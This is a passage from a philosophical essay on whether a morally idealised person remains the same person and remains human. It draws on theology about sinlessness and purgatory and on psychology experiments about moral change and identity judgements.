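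If "becoming someone else" means ceasing to exist, hardly anyone would dispute the claim. If it means a great change of character, the claim is doubtful, because many people would accept such a change for much smaller rewards. Aristotle seems to intend the stricter meaning, but he also says that each of us is, or is most of all, the part that thinks. That allows a third reading, on which Anna, if she is mainly her intellect, might lose her quick temper and most of her appetites and be more herself than before. In Book X, Aristotle tells his readers to ignore the advice that mortals should think only mortal thoughts, and to live as far as they can by the divine element in them.

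The passages are easier to reconcile if "as far as they can" is a real limit. Anna can think about eternal things in the evenings, but she still has to eat. Aristotle also finds it absurd to imagine the gods keeping contracts or facing danger bravely, since they have no debts and nothing to fear. On that view, moral perfection would not bring Anna closer to being a goddess, because she could be perfectly brave only if something could hurt her and perfectly generous only if she had something to lose.

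### A sinless man

Christians have traditionally believed that one person was both morally perfect and fully human. The Council of Chalcedon declared in 451 that Christ was truly God and truly man, and like us in everything except sin. If this doctrine is even coherent, sin cannot be essential to being human.

The philosopher Thomas Morris defended its coherence by distinguishing the properties that all humans happen to have from those that a being must have to be human. Every human until the twentieth century stayed within a few miles of the earth's surface, but the first astronauts were still human. Likewise, even if every human so far has told a lie, someone who never lied could still be human.

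In the sixteenth century, the Lutheran theologian Matthias Flacius came close to the opposite view, arguing that original sin had become the very substance of human beings since Adam's fall. Other Lutherans rejected this in the Formula of Concord of 1577. They thought Flacius had confused human nature with its corruption, partly because Christ had taken on human nature without sin, and partly because God would one day raise human beings without it.

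The Christian tradition regards Adam and Eve before the fall, and everyone in heaven, as sinless and only human. So on this view, a sinless human need not also be God, as Christ was.

The Christ of the gospels also keeps many human limits. He gets hungry and tired, weeps for a dead friend, and dreads his execution. He says he doesn't know the day the world will end, and Turner (2017) notes in *Purgatory Puzzles* that theologians often cite this as an example of his finite knowledge. So he has none of the faults that idealising a person's character would remove, but he lacks the full information that an ideal advisor needs. A mind like this would be much more typically human than galaxy Joe's. It may still differ from other human minds in one way, because theologians disagree about whether Christ ever felt an inner pull towards wrongdoing, as everyone else does.

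Readers who don't accept the doctrine can still use the distinction between faults, such as cruelty, and limits, such as needing sleep. An idealisation that removed only faults would make Anna unusual, but she would still learn by trial and error and forget where she had put her keys.

### Made perfect in an instant

Unlike Christ, other people would have to become perfect, and most die before they have got very far. Catholics believe that those on their way to heaven complete the change in purgatory, a state of purification after death. The Protestant reformers rejected purgatory as unbiblical, and The Christian Century describes the usual Protestant hope as instant sanctification, in which God removes all remaining sinfulness at death or immediately afterwards.

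Brown (1985), in *No Heaven Without Purgatory*, argued that philosophical reasons favour something close to the Catholic view. His temporal argument, which Turner quotes, runs roughly as follows:

1. People are morally imperfect when they die.
2. Everyone in heaven is morally perfect.
3. So people must change either abruptly or gradually, in some state between death and heaven.
4. We cannot conceive of an abrupt change of this kind in beings who live in time.
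5. So if heaven exists, purgatory does too.

The argument depends on its fourth step, which Brown supports by arguing that a human being could not survive such an abrupt change, so the perfect being in heaven would be a replacement, however well it remembered the sinner's life. Jerry Walls, the best-known Protestant defender of purgatory, agrees. He compares forming a character to a journey, and says that nobody can walk out of a drugstore in Montreal, turn the corner and arrive at the Taj Mahal.

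Green (2015), in *The Jet Lag Theory of Purgatory*, describes a cowardly, arrogant film character called Bob, who leaves the screen and returns a moment later without his faults. The audience might suspect an impostor, though they would accept the new Bob if he had changed over the course of the film. The example shows that sudden changes are suspicious, but the suspicion is about the evidence that he is the same man. If the camera had stayed on Bob while his face softened, the audience would know he was not an impostor, and they would probably ask what had happened to him.

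*The Sanctification Argument for Purgatory* (Vander Laan, 2007) summarises a dilemma that Justin Barnard presents in *Purgatory and the Dilemma of Sanctification*. Some of the saved have characters so settled that they can no longer sin, and Barnard calls the rest "lapsable". If nobody who could sin can be in heaven, either faith does not guarantee the lapsable a place there, or God must change them before they enter.

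If God can do this at once, it is hard to see why he waits until people are dead, when doing it earlier could have prevented so much harm. Perhaps he waits because it is better for people to help improve themselves, but that reason would apply just as well after death, and so it supports purgatory. Neal Judisch makes the same point in *Sanctification, Satisfaction, and the Purpose of Purgatory*. He also argues that purgatory as moral growth differs little from the older idea of it as a place where people make amends for their sins.

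Vander Laan finds a gap in the dilemma, because people who are able to sin could be in heaven as long as they never do so there. Similarly, nobody can stand while sitting, but a five-year-old who is sitting is still able to stand. God might keep a woman who tends to lie about her past away from situations in which she would lie, and give her others in which telling the truth gradually became easier. She could then enter heaven as she is and finish changing there. This avoids both purgatory and the sudden change, though for a while she would be honest only because she was kept out of situations in which she would lie.

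The gradual view has trouble explaining who goes through purgatory. Almost all souls would be there without their bodies, and *Personal identity and Purgatory* (Hershenov and Koch-Hershenov, 2006) notes that Aquinas did not think a soul without a body was the person. If he was right, none of us will ever be in purgatory, even if our souls are. Hershenov and Koch-Hershenov turn to Parfit's idea that identity is not what matters. But a defender of the gradual view who relies on this idea can hardly object that instant perfection would destroy identity.

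### How long a change must take

Turner rejects the fourth step on biblical grounds. Paul told the Christians of Corinth that when Christ returned they would all change "in the twinkling of an eye". His letters to them show that they were far from perfect. Whatever will happen is possible, so if Paul was right, imperfect people can become perfect in an instant and survive. A defender of purgatory could suppose that everyone alive at that moment will already be perfect. But then Christ could not return for a very long time, and Christians have traditionally held that he might come at any moment.

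The argument has no force for people who don't share Paul's expectations, but Turner has another that doesn't depend on them. He asks defenders of purgatory how long the change has to take. If an instant is too short, then surely one second is too, and so are two or three. Any figure they choose will look arbitrary. Turner infers that they have given no good reason to think an instant is too short.

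This argument is too hasty. Nobody can say how many grains make a heap, but one grain is still not a heap. Turner admits that his argument will persuade only those who find such puzzles compelling. Still, it challenges the idea that duration itself keeps a person in existence, because anyone who defends that idea should be able to say what the extra time contributes.

Turner's more serious objection concerns a person who dies two seconds before Christ returns. If she needs years to change, she has run out of time, and even God cannot make her perfect without destroying her.

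Rutledge (2018), in *Purgatory, Hypertime, & Temporal Experience*, proposes that God could move a sinner into a second dimension of time, let her spend as long there as she needs to change, and return her to the moment she left. In Rutledge's example, Bethany is about to be late for a meeting because she has had no coffee. God takes her out of ordinary time for the fifteen minutes she needs to make and drink a cup, and she arrives on time. Rutledge's other proposal, which does not require a second dimension of time, is that the change only has to feel gradual. People sometimes report living through long periods in a short dream, and a sinner might similarly experience years of moral struggle in what is objectively a moment.

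If that is enough, purgatory need take only an instant of clock time, as long as the sinner has a series of experiences through which she can change. Walls's own example supports this. He says readers of *A Christmas Carol* would be bewildered if Scrooge had turned from a miser into a generous man in an instant. But in Dickens's story the change takes only one night, and it makes sense because the ghosts show Scrooge his lonely childhood, the woman he lost and his own neglected grave, and he responds to what he sees.

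### Four ways to become honest

To separate speed from understanding, we can imagine the woman who lies about her past, whom we will call Ruth, reaching exactly the same perfect character by four different routes.

| | Ruth understands the change and takes part | Ruth has no part in it |
|---|---|---|
| Thirty years | She catches herself lying, apologises, and slowly loses the habit | God removes a few faults every year while she is asleep |
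| One night | She relives the harm her lies have done, as Scrooge might, and resolves to stop | She wakes up perfect and has no idea why |

On the biological account, she is Ruth in all four cases, because the same animal is alive throughout. On Parfit's criterion, the answer depends largely on how many of her psychological connections involve her faults. If a fifth of them do, even the sudden change leaves four-fifths intact, far more than the half he requires from one day to the next. A perfect Ruth would presumably still speak Italian, remember her mother and dislike the sea.

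Suppose instead that her faults have shaped nearly everything about her, so that only 40 per cent of her connections can survive. A change in one night breaks the chain. If the change is spread evenly over two days, about 63 per cent survive each day (0.63 × 0.63 ≈ 0.4), and the chain holds. Even a change that left 1 per cent of her connections would need only a week, at about 52 per cent a day. So the criterion favours gradual change here, as it did for Anna. But a week would be little comfort to anyone who feared instant perfection, because the Ruth at the end would have no more in common with the original than if she had changed overnight.

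The cause of the change matters too. The narrow version of Parfit's criterion rules out radical change by unwanted tampering, which counts against both cases in the right-hand column, including the slow one. The narrative account also counts against both. If Ruth's faults vanished gradually in her sleep, she might notice every few years that she no longer envied her sister, and be as puzzled as if she had woken up perfect.

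So the left-hand column seems safer than the right, whichever row we choose. Slowness usually helps because it gives people time to find reasons for changing, to try out new habits and to object. But slowness alone is no protection, since Armstrong's seven versions would be no less alarming if each had lasted a century. Sudden conversions may also be less sudden than they look. Brown's notes on Paul, who stopped persecuting Christians after a vision on the road to Damascus, cite one scholar who thought that arguments with Greek-speaking Christians had prepared him for the change. They also cite Carl Jung's view that fanatics are compensating for secret doubts.

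Some kinds of perfection may still need time. Green suggests that perfection might consist in a certain relationship with God. God could make Ruth loving in an instant, but he could not instantly make her someone who had loved him for thirty years. Similarly, a marriage is valuable partly because of its shared history, which no change to one person's character can supply.

Ruth may also survive but have little reason to look forward to life in heaven. *Practical Identity*, an essay on the afterlife, distinguishes being numerically the same person from being the same in the sense that gives us a practical stake in someone's future. It argues that people in an afterlife might lead meaningful lives without being identical to us in this practical sense. If Ruth has lied to protect a reputation she values above everything else, the honest woman in heaven may seem like a stranger to her now, but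 if she has for years been ashamed of lying, that woman is the person she has been trying to become.

### Whether the perfect are free

Once Ruth is perfect, she will be unable to lie. Many philosophers think a person acts freely only if she could have done otherwise, so Ruth's honesty in heaven may seem more mechanical than virtuous.

Timothy Pawl and Kevin Timpe answered this worry in a 2009 article. They argue that someone in heaven cannot sin because of her character, which she formed through free choices earlier in her life. Most people already have a few limits of this kind. A decent man could not bring himself to drown his neighbour's child for five pounds, and nobody thinks him less free for it. Pawl and Timpe add that those in heaven still choose between good things. Ruth could not decide to deceive her sister, but she could decide whether to visit her or write to her, and her character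 would not determine which she chose.

Their answer works best if Ruth overcame most of her faults herself. If God removed them while she slept, her inability to lie did not come from her own choices. One could reply that she asked for God's help, and that a patient who asks for an operation is partly responsible for her recovery. But the patient knows roughly what the surgeon will remove, while someone who asks to become perfect may have very little idea how much God will have to remove.

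Anselm, the eleventh-century theologian, denied that the ability to sin was any part of freedom, because God and the good angels cannot sin and are freer than we are. If he was right, God could perfect Ruth in an instant without making her less free. But God could also have created everyone perfect from the start, which makes Barnard's question about why he waits harder to answer. Pawl and Timpe can reply that people created perfect could not have formed their own characters, and that forming one's own character is valuable enough to justify the risk.

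Heaven would also remove much of what troubled Wolf. Her saint has no time for the oboe because other people are starving, and Wolf herself says this obstacle is practical. In heaven nobody is hungry, so Ruth could practise all afternoon just because she liked the sound. Nobody would need her help, though she would still have to be willing to put the oboe down if someone did.

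## Experiments on who counts as the same person and as human

When Ruth's sister meets the honest woman in heaven, she will have to decide whether that woman is still Ruth. Psychologists have asked several thousand people about similar cases, most of them Americans answering online surveys. The answers show which changes people find hardest to accept, but researchers disagree about whether they reveal anything about identity.

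### Losing a conscience and losing a memory

Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, told 148 Americans about Jim, an accountant who injures his head in a car crash in 2049. Doctors replace the damaged parts of his brain with fresh tissue. In one version of the story, the patient thinks and acts exactly as before. In each of the others, he has lost one thing. Each participant read one version and rated their agreement that the patient was still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree), with 4 as neutral.

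| What the patient has lost | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3 |
| The ability to recognise objects | 2.7 |
| All memories from before the accident | 3.7 |
| All desires | 3.7 |
| His conscience | 4.8 |

Only the loss of conscience moved the average rating past neutral. Participants were more willing to accept as Jim a man who remembered nothing than one who remembered everything but no longer cared if people suffered, although Locke's readers would have expected memory to matter most. When participants explained their answers, 61 per cent of those who had read about the missing conscience said that morality was what gave a person his identity, while only 34 per cent of those who had read about the missing memories said the same of memory.

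In the next study, 209 people imagined pills that each removed one trait without affecting the rest of the mind. They rated how much each pill would change a person, from 0 per cent (the same person as before) to 100 per cent (completely different). Moral traits averaged 61 per cent, personality traits 52, desires 40, memories 39 and perception 38. Ratings for memories varied widely. Losing cherished memories of time spent with one's parents scored 53, while losing memories of commuting to work scored 22, less than a cure for short-sightedness. Losing the ability to recognise loved ones scored 69, compared with 19 for celebrities. Strohminger and Nichols conclude that memories matter to the extent that they connect a person with other people.

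Some of the pills removed faults, as an idealisation would, and participants expected these to change a person substantially. They thought curing someone of psychopathy would change him by 74 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for taking away his empathy or curing him of being a jerk.

Two further studies used supernatural stories. In one, 318 people imagined that Jim's soul had moved into a new body, and they expected his moral traits to go with it more than his memories or tastes. People who didn't believe in souls showed the same pattern. In the other, 118 people compared pairs of traits and judged which trait in each pair was more likely to survive reincarnation. They chose each of the ten moral traits more often than any of the ten non-moral traits. For example, they chose honesty in 89 per cent of its comparisons and intelligence in 38 per cent.

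In the last study, 79 people imagined meeting a friend they hadn't seen for forty years and rated how much various changes would alter his true self. Becoming racist scored 74 per cent and becoming cruel 71, but becoming honest or generous also scored 61. Becoming better at planning ahead scored 39, and better at multitasking 32. These results suggest that Anna's old colleagues would think an improvement in her character changed her true self more than an improvement in her intellect, at least if the intellectual gains were as modest as these.

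### Husbands and wives of people with dementia

Jim is fictional, but Strohminger and Nichols (2015) studied how people judge those they know in real life. They recruited 248 volunteers through online support groups for the families and friends of people with three diseases. Alzheimer's disease typically impairs memory, while frontotemporal dementia often makes people dishonest, tactless or indifferent to others. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) mainly destroys control of the muscles, so it served as a comparison. About three-quarters of the volunteers described a husband, wife or partner, and most saw the patient every day.

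The volunteers rated how far the patient still seemed to be the same person underneath, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The average was 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia. Severity doesn't explain these differences, because the volunteers thought all three diseases had disrupted daily life about equally.

Strohminger and Nichols then estimated the separate effect of each symptom on a combined measure of how much the patient's identity seemed to have changed. Change in moral traits, such as honesty and loyalty, had a standardised effect of 0.73. If two patients differed by one standard deviation in moral change and were alike in everything else measured, their apparent identity change would be expected to differ by 0.73 standard deviations. Problems with language had a much smaller effect, 0.15. Memory loss, depression and changes in traits like humour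 and curiosity had no measurable effect. Moral change was the only symptom that made a reliable difference even among Alzheimer's patients, whose most obvious symptom is forgetting.

These volunteers knew the patients far better than anyone can know a character in a story. But the same volunteer both reported the moral change and made the judgement about identity. A woman who feels that she has lost her husband may remember him as kinder than he was, or judge his present behaviour more harshly. Strohminger and Nichols partly addressed this by testing whether damage to the relationship could explain the judgements about identity. They found that the damage explained the judgements less well than the judgements explained the damage. But a single survey can't show which came first.

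Relationships seem to be part of the explanation. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) found that people expected to change more if they lost memories or widely shared moral beliefs, such as the belief that murder is wrong, than if their preferences changed. The more a change would affect their relationships, the more they thought it would affect who they were. Giving this much weight to shared beliefs is nearly the opposite of Parfit's suggestion that distinctive traits deserve extra weight. Armstrong 7 had lost only the common belief that people matter more than rocks, but his friends would probably regard that loss as the most important thing about him.

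### Kind Phineas and cruel Phineas

In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the head of Phineas Gage, an American railway worker. Gage survived, but his friends said he had become so rude and unreliable that he was "no longer Gage". Philosophers have often cited his case as evidence that a large enough change of character seems to end a person's existence.

Phineas Gage changed for the worse, and Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, asked whether an equally large improvement would seem as destructive to his identity. Half of the 140 participants read about a kind Phineas whom the accident made cruel, and half about a cruel Phineas whom it made kind. They were then told that Art thinks Phineas is one person who has changed, while Bart thinks the original Phineas has died and somebody else now exists. Participants rated whom they agreed with on a scale from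 1 (fully with Art) to 7 (fully with Bart). The average was 3.3 when Phineas became cruel and 2.6 when he became kind.

The direction of the change therefore made a fairly small difference. Participants were less sure that the cruel man was Phineas, but both averages were on Art's side of the scale, so as a group they did not think that Phineas had died.

Tobia repeated the experiment with Parfit's young Russian, whose wife promises to stop him from going back on his plan to give his land to the peasants. Another 140 people read either this story or one in which the young man wants to keep the land and the older man wants to give it away. The average was 3.6 for the original story and 2.9 for the reversed one. The older Russian may therefore seem like a different man partly because readers dislike what he has become. This result is weaker evidence about identity alone than the Phineas result,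 because Art and Bart also disagreed about whether the wife was bound by her promise.

Readers' responses to fiction suggest that the effect may extend to intelligence. In Daniel Keyes's novel *Flowers for Algernon*, surgery makes Charlie, a man with an intellectual disability, exceptionally clever, but he later loses what he gained. Tobia points out that some readers see the clever Charlie as the real one, finally set free, and his later decline as a kind of death, even though Charlie is very similar at the beginning and end of the novel.

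### The good self underneath

The usual explanation is that people believe everyone has a true self, a core that makes each person who he is, and that this core is morally good. De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity*, argue that people think a cruel man who becomes kind has found himself because his goodness has emerged, but that a kind man who becomes cruel is no longer the man they knew.

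On this account, people think of goodness in a person much as they think of the inner nature of an animal. A skunk without its stripe is still a skunk, but most people think it would become something else if its genetic make-up changed. Similarly, they tend to believe that good traits are innate, lasting and often hidden. De Freitas and colleagues report that people with a low opinion of humanity hold much the same belief, as do people in three cultures that emphasise ties between people more than the individual.

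The belief in a true self may be widespread and still be false. Poth says in *The psychology behind "Just be yourself"* that many psychologists doubt that true selves exist. The belief may appeal to people because it is comforting, as Velleman suspected of Frankfurt's ideal of wholeheartedness.

If people look for goodness in a person's true self, what they find will depend on what they consider good. Strohminger and Nichols cite evidence that people's own moral beliefs affect whether they attribute someone's moral change to his true self. A socialist may think that a landowner who gives away his estate is acting from his true self, while the landowner's brother thinks he is mentally unwell.

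The account also doesn't imply that improvement preserves identity. *Investigating the Moral Self* reports that moral change in either direction disrupted identity more than memory loss did. It also reports that people with more psychopathic traits gave morality less weight, or no extra weight at all, so the finding that moral traits matter most depends partly on who is answering.

### Who people expect to become

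Most of these experiments concern other people, but someone deciding whether to trust her idealised self has to think about her own future. In *Personal change and the continuity of the self*, Molouki and Bartels (2017) asked 292 people to imagine changes in forty of their own characteristics. Participants rated how far each change would stop them from being themselves, from 0 (no disruption) to 100 (nothing of them would be left). The average rating was 27 for improvements and 50 for declines. Some participants were told only that a characteristic would change, not how, and their average was 44, much closer to that for declines.

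In a second study, 299 people each picked a characteristic they expected to improve, one they expected to stay the same and one they expected to get worse. They then imagined each characteristic improving, staying the same and getting worse.

| What the person expected | It improves | It stays the same | It gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 19 | 34 | 69 |
| No change | 26 | 18 | 72 |
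| Decline | 43 | 33 | 39 |

Declines were usually the most disruptive, but expectations mattered a great deal. An improvement in something people had expected to get worse scored 43, about the same as the expected decline. If Anna has watched her mother grow forgetful and expects the same for herself, a perfect memory at seventy might seem almost as strange to her as memory loss.

Wishes had a similar effect. In a third study, of 310 people, a characteristic they wanted to improve scored 15 if it improved and 33 if it stayed the same. Molouki and Bartels conclude that people define themselves partly by who they want to be. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's idea that a person's wish to be better belongs to her volition, and fits Callard's aspirant, who would lose something of herself if she stopped trying.

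People do not want to improve everything, though. When participants picked out moral characteristics, 79 per cent of their choices were traits they wanted to keep unchanged. Strohminger and Nichols mention a related finding that people were especially reluctant to take drugs to enhance their kindness and empathy. A person may therefore hope to lose her temper less often and still dislike the idea of changing her moral character thoroughly.

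Molouki and Bartels also tested whether participants were simply comparing each change with their ideal selves. In a fourth study, with 399 participants, some rated how far each change would leave them from that ideal, and others were asked about being themselves. Staying the same scored 37 on the question about the ideal and 21 on the question about being themselves, while improvement scored 20 and 26 respectively. People seem to know that they could remain themselves without becoming ideal, and that getting closer to the ideal may make them slightly less themselves.

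### Whether anyone thinks Phineas died

All these studies ask whether someone is "still Jim", "the same person" or "really myself". In *Nothing Personal* (2018), the psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom objected that the answers may reflect judgments about how similar a person is to her earlier self, rather than about numerical identity.

De Freitas and colleagues replied that similarity can't explain why people judge identity differently after improvement and decline. A man who goes from kind to cruel changes exactly as much as one who goes from cruel to kind, and the similarity judgements they measured did not account for the judgements of identity. They also thought that Gage's family and the relatives of dementia patients meant what they said, and that these relatives felt only a shell of the person was left. They considered facts about passports and taxes irrelevant, since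 a person's legal identity can outlast the person.

Starmans and Bloom replied in *If You Become Evil, Do You Die?* They accepted that people believe in a good true self, a belief Bloom had helped to discover, but argued that it explains the difference without anyone ceasing to exist. If people think a cruel man was good underneath all along, they will regard his becoming kind as a smaller change. Kindness can be the most important thing about Bob without being necessary for him to continue existing. As for what Gage's family said, people also say "I'm not myself today" without meaning that they have literally become someone else.

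The dispute is hard to settle in English because "the same" has both meanings, so speakers need some other way to show which one they intend. Lithuanian has a separate expression for each. INCET's *New paper co-authored by Vilius Dranseika*, an announcement from a Polish research centre for ethics, describes a task that uses this difference.

In *One—But Not the Same*, Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues gave Tobia's story to 301 people, adding a line that said Phineas grew up in Brooklyn, and analysed the answers of 268. They first asked Tobia's question and got nearly the same result as he had, with averages of 3.3 for the man who became cruel and 2.7 for the man who became kind. They then asked how many people the story described, not counting Art, Bart and the doctors. Of the participants who had read about the decline, 92 per cent answered one, as did 93 per cent of those who had read about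 the improvement. Participants also agreed strongly that the man after the accident had once had the opposite character.

This is good evidence for Starmans and Bloom's view. If many participants had believed that one man died and another took his place, they should have counted two persons. A critic who says they were counting bodies has to explain why they would do so when asked how many persons there are.

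*The Moral Self and Moral Duties* addresses the objection differently, with experiments in which people considered a body-swapping story and then decided which of two patients should die, or be left alone in a care home. The results suggested that people were judging by something like identity, not just similarity. But people may feel they owe more to a patient with a conscience than to one without, whichever is the original, so this evidence seems weaker than the evidence from counting.

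It remains puzzling that people who count only one man are tempted to say he isn't Phineas. *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts* points out that if the changed man tried to withdraw money from Phineas's account, nobody would turn him away for not being Phineas. Dual character concepts have two standards for membership. A woman who runs experiments all day but cares nothing for the truth is a scientist by one standard but not by the other. If "Phineas" works in a similar way, people can say without contradicting themselves that the cruel man is Phineas and that the real Phineas has gone.

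People do think identity can change in more extreme cases. De Freitas and Rips (2024), in *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?*, mention a study about Tom, who receives brain tissue from a dead donor. Most participants said Tom's identity had changed if all of his brain tissue came from the donor, but not if three-quarters did. Parfit thought that in the middle of such a range there might be no answer to whether someone is still the same person, but these participants seemed to think there was one, and that identity changed only close to full replacement.

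### Being in two places at once

People's judgements about who is "the same person" can express identity only if they are transitive, which rules out one person being identical to two different people. In a scenario from an experiment that De Freitas and Rips discuss, a machine copies Derek and sends one copy to hug his mother on Mars and the other to hug his wife on Venus. Seventy per cent of participants said that Derek hugged both women. In another study, most people who imagined splitting in two divided $100,000 equally between the two resulting people.

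Some researchers concluded that the ordinary idea of a person allows one person to be two. How the money was divided is weak evidence for this, since parents divide their estates equally among their children without being identical to them. De Freitas and Rips suspected that many participants had not thought through their answers about Derek.

They therefore asked people to imagine being duplicated and to say which person they would be. Participants were more willing to identify with the copy if the original died, and tended to go back to identifying with the original if it was revived. They acted as if only one candidate at a time could be them, and it was the one with the stronger claim. Similarly, under Parfit's criterion, a person survives only if nobody else has an equal claim to be her.

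De Freitas and Rips then had the original body disappear and leave two identical people, so that neither was the stronger candidate. More participants now said that both were the original, but fewer did so once they had to consider practical consequences, such as whether both could share a bedroom with the original's spouse. When participants imagined the split from the inside, they reported that they could take up only one point of view at a time. Most people therefore seem to treat a person as one individual, even if their quick answers to odd questions sometimes suggest otherwise. If someone copied Francene and repaired the copies differently, her brother might at first call them both Francene, but he would probably change his mind once he had to deal with both of them.

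### Two ways of seeming less than human

Strohminger and Nichols suggest that people may give morality so much weight because it is central to being human, whereas even a worm has memory. The findings on what makes someone seem human are more complicated.

The Australian psychologist Nick Haslam distinguishes two dimensions of perceived humanness. Human uniqueness covers the traits people think separate humans from other animals, such as self-control, refinement, reason and a moral sense. What he calls human nature covers the traits they think are typical of humans and missing in machines, such as emotion, warmth, curiosity and individuality. People see someone who seems to lack the first set of traits as coarse or childish, like an animal, and someone who seems to lack the second as cold and mechanical, like a robot.

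Some faults belong to human nature in this sense. People find jealousy and impatience unattractive but typically human, and don't expect them of machines. In four studies reported in the 2012 paper *Our Flaws Are More Human Than Yours*, Peter Koval, Haslam and others found that people considered a fault more a part of human nature when their own group had it than when another group did. They found no such difference for good traits. The bias was stronger when participants felt that their group was under threat, perhaps because calling a fault "only human" is a way of excusing it.

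So Anna's friends might say that her temper is only human, while a parent who has complained about her to the school might not. The experiments suggest that friends would be more likely than strangers to think that a person who lost her faults had lost part of her humanity, but did not test whether people without faults seem less human.

In their 2019 paper *Human or Robot?*, Noah Castelo, Bernd Schmitt and Miklos Sarvary studied reactions to people who use products that enhance the mind. Participants saw users as less capable of emotion and more like robots when the products took them beyond normal human ability, but not when the same products only restored an ability they had lost. The reaction seems to depend on whether users cross the normal limit, which is also where Agar draws the line between moderate and radical enhancement.

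In a 2007 survey, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked people to compare the minds of various characters, including a baby, a dog, a robot and God, whose mind is supposed to be perfect. Participants credited God with a lot of self-control, planning and moral judgement, but very little capacity to feel things such as hunger, fear and pain. This shows that people can think very highly of a mind without expecting it to feel much, though the result may not carry over to a person who became perfect, since God is not a former human.

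### What people might say about an idealised Anna

No experiment has tested how people judge a complete idealisation. Participants usually judged one change at a time, and the changes were easy to picture, such as a friend becoming kinder or a pill removing shyness. Any prediction about an idealised Anna who is kinder, has no faults and thinks far better than any human is therefore an inference, and the evidence for it is weaker the more she changes.

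Suppose Anna first becomes kinder. Her friends would probably regard this as the real Anna coming out, especially if she had long wished for it. They would count her as the same person, and her warmth might make her seem more human as well as more humane. If she then lost every fault, she would have more self-control than anyone they knew, but fewer of the weaknesses they associate with human nature. They might begin to feel about her as Wolf did about moral saints. If her intellect also went far beyond the human limit, they might come to see her as something like a very benevolent machine.

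They would then be saying that she was still Anna but no longer quite human. By contrast, they might say that Gage was no longer the same person, though nobody thought his swearing made him less human.

The prediction could fail in several ways. Her kindness might offset the coldness that people see in enhanced minds, or her intelligence might make them doubt that the kindness was sincere. Expectations could matter too, since Molouki and Bartels found that unexpected improvements were more disruptive, and hardly anyone expects to become perfect. The ratings also can't simply be added together, because twelve moral traits in the pill study scored between 52 and 74 per cent each, which would give an impossible total of several hundred per cent.

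People would also have to agree that she had improved. If the idealised Anna decided that a wasp's suffering mattered as much as a pupil's, many parents would say that something terrible had happened to her. An eighteenth-century slave owner might have said the same of a son who came home an abolitionist. So the preference for improvement gives an idealised person some protection only while the people around her already admire her new values.

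### Why a majority cannot settle the question

Tobia argues that his results leave philosophers with a choice. If the direction of a change is irrelevant to whether a person survives it, then intuitions about Gage and the Russian are unreliable, because direction affects them. If direction does matter, then identity depends partly on values, and philosophers can't settle questions of identity before questions of right and wrong.

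The first option seems better. If becoming cruel could end a man's existence, the cruel Phineas would not have been the son of Phineas's mother and could not have owned Phineas's house. A philosopher could avoid this by saying that he kept his legal identity but lost his numerical identity, but Schwenkler and colleagues' participants saw no need to posit a second man. The experiments mainly undermine the argument that somebody must have died because the changed Gage seems so strange.

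Even unanimous answers would not settle who is the same person. Seventy per cent of people said that Derek hugged both his wife and his mother, which would mean that the man on Mars was the man on Venus, but their agreement cannot make that true. In *Natural belief in persistent selves*, Collier defends the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume's view that we believe in lasting selves because our imagination misleads us, and argues that recent psychology supports it. If he is right, agreement about who persists might show only that people share the same bias.

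"Person" is an ordinary word, so ordinary speakers have some authority over what it means, and it matters that nine out of ten count one Phineas. But knowing what a word means doesn't tell us everything about the thing it refers to. For example, people used "whale" competently for centuries while believing that whales were fish.

These judgements still matter in practice. In the dementia study, relationships had suffered most where the patient no longer seemed to be the same person. A wife may know that the patient is the person she married and still need help with the feeling that she lives with a stranger.
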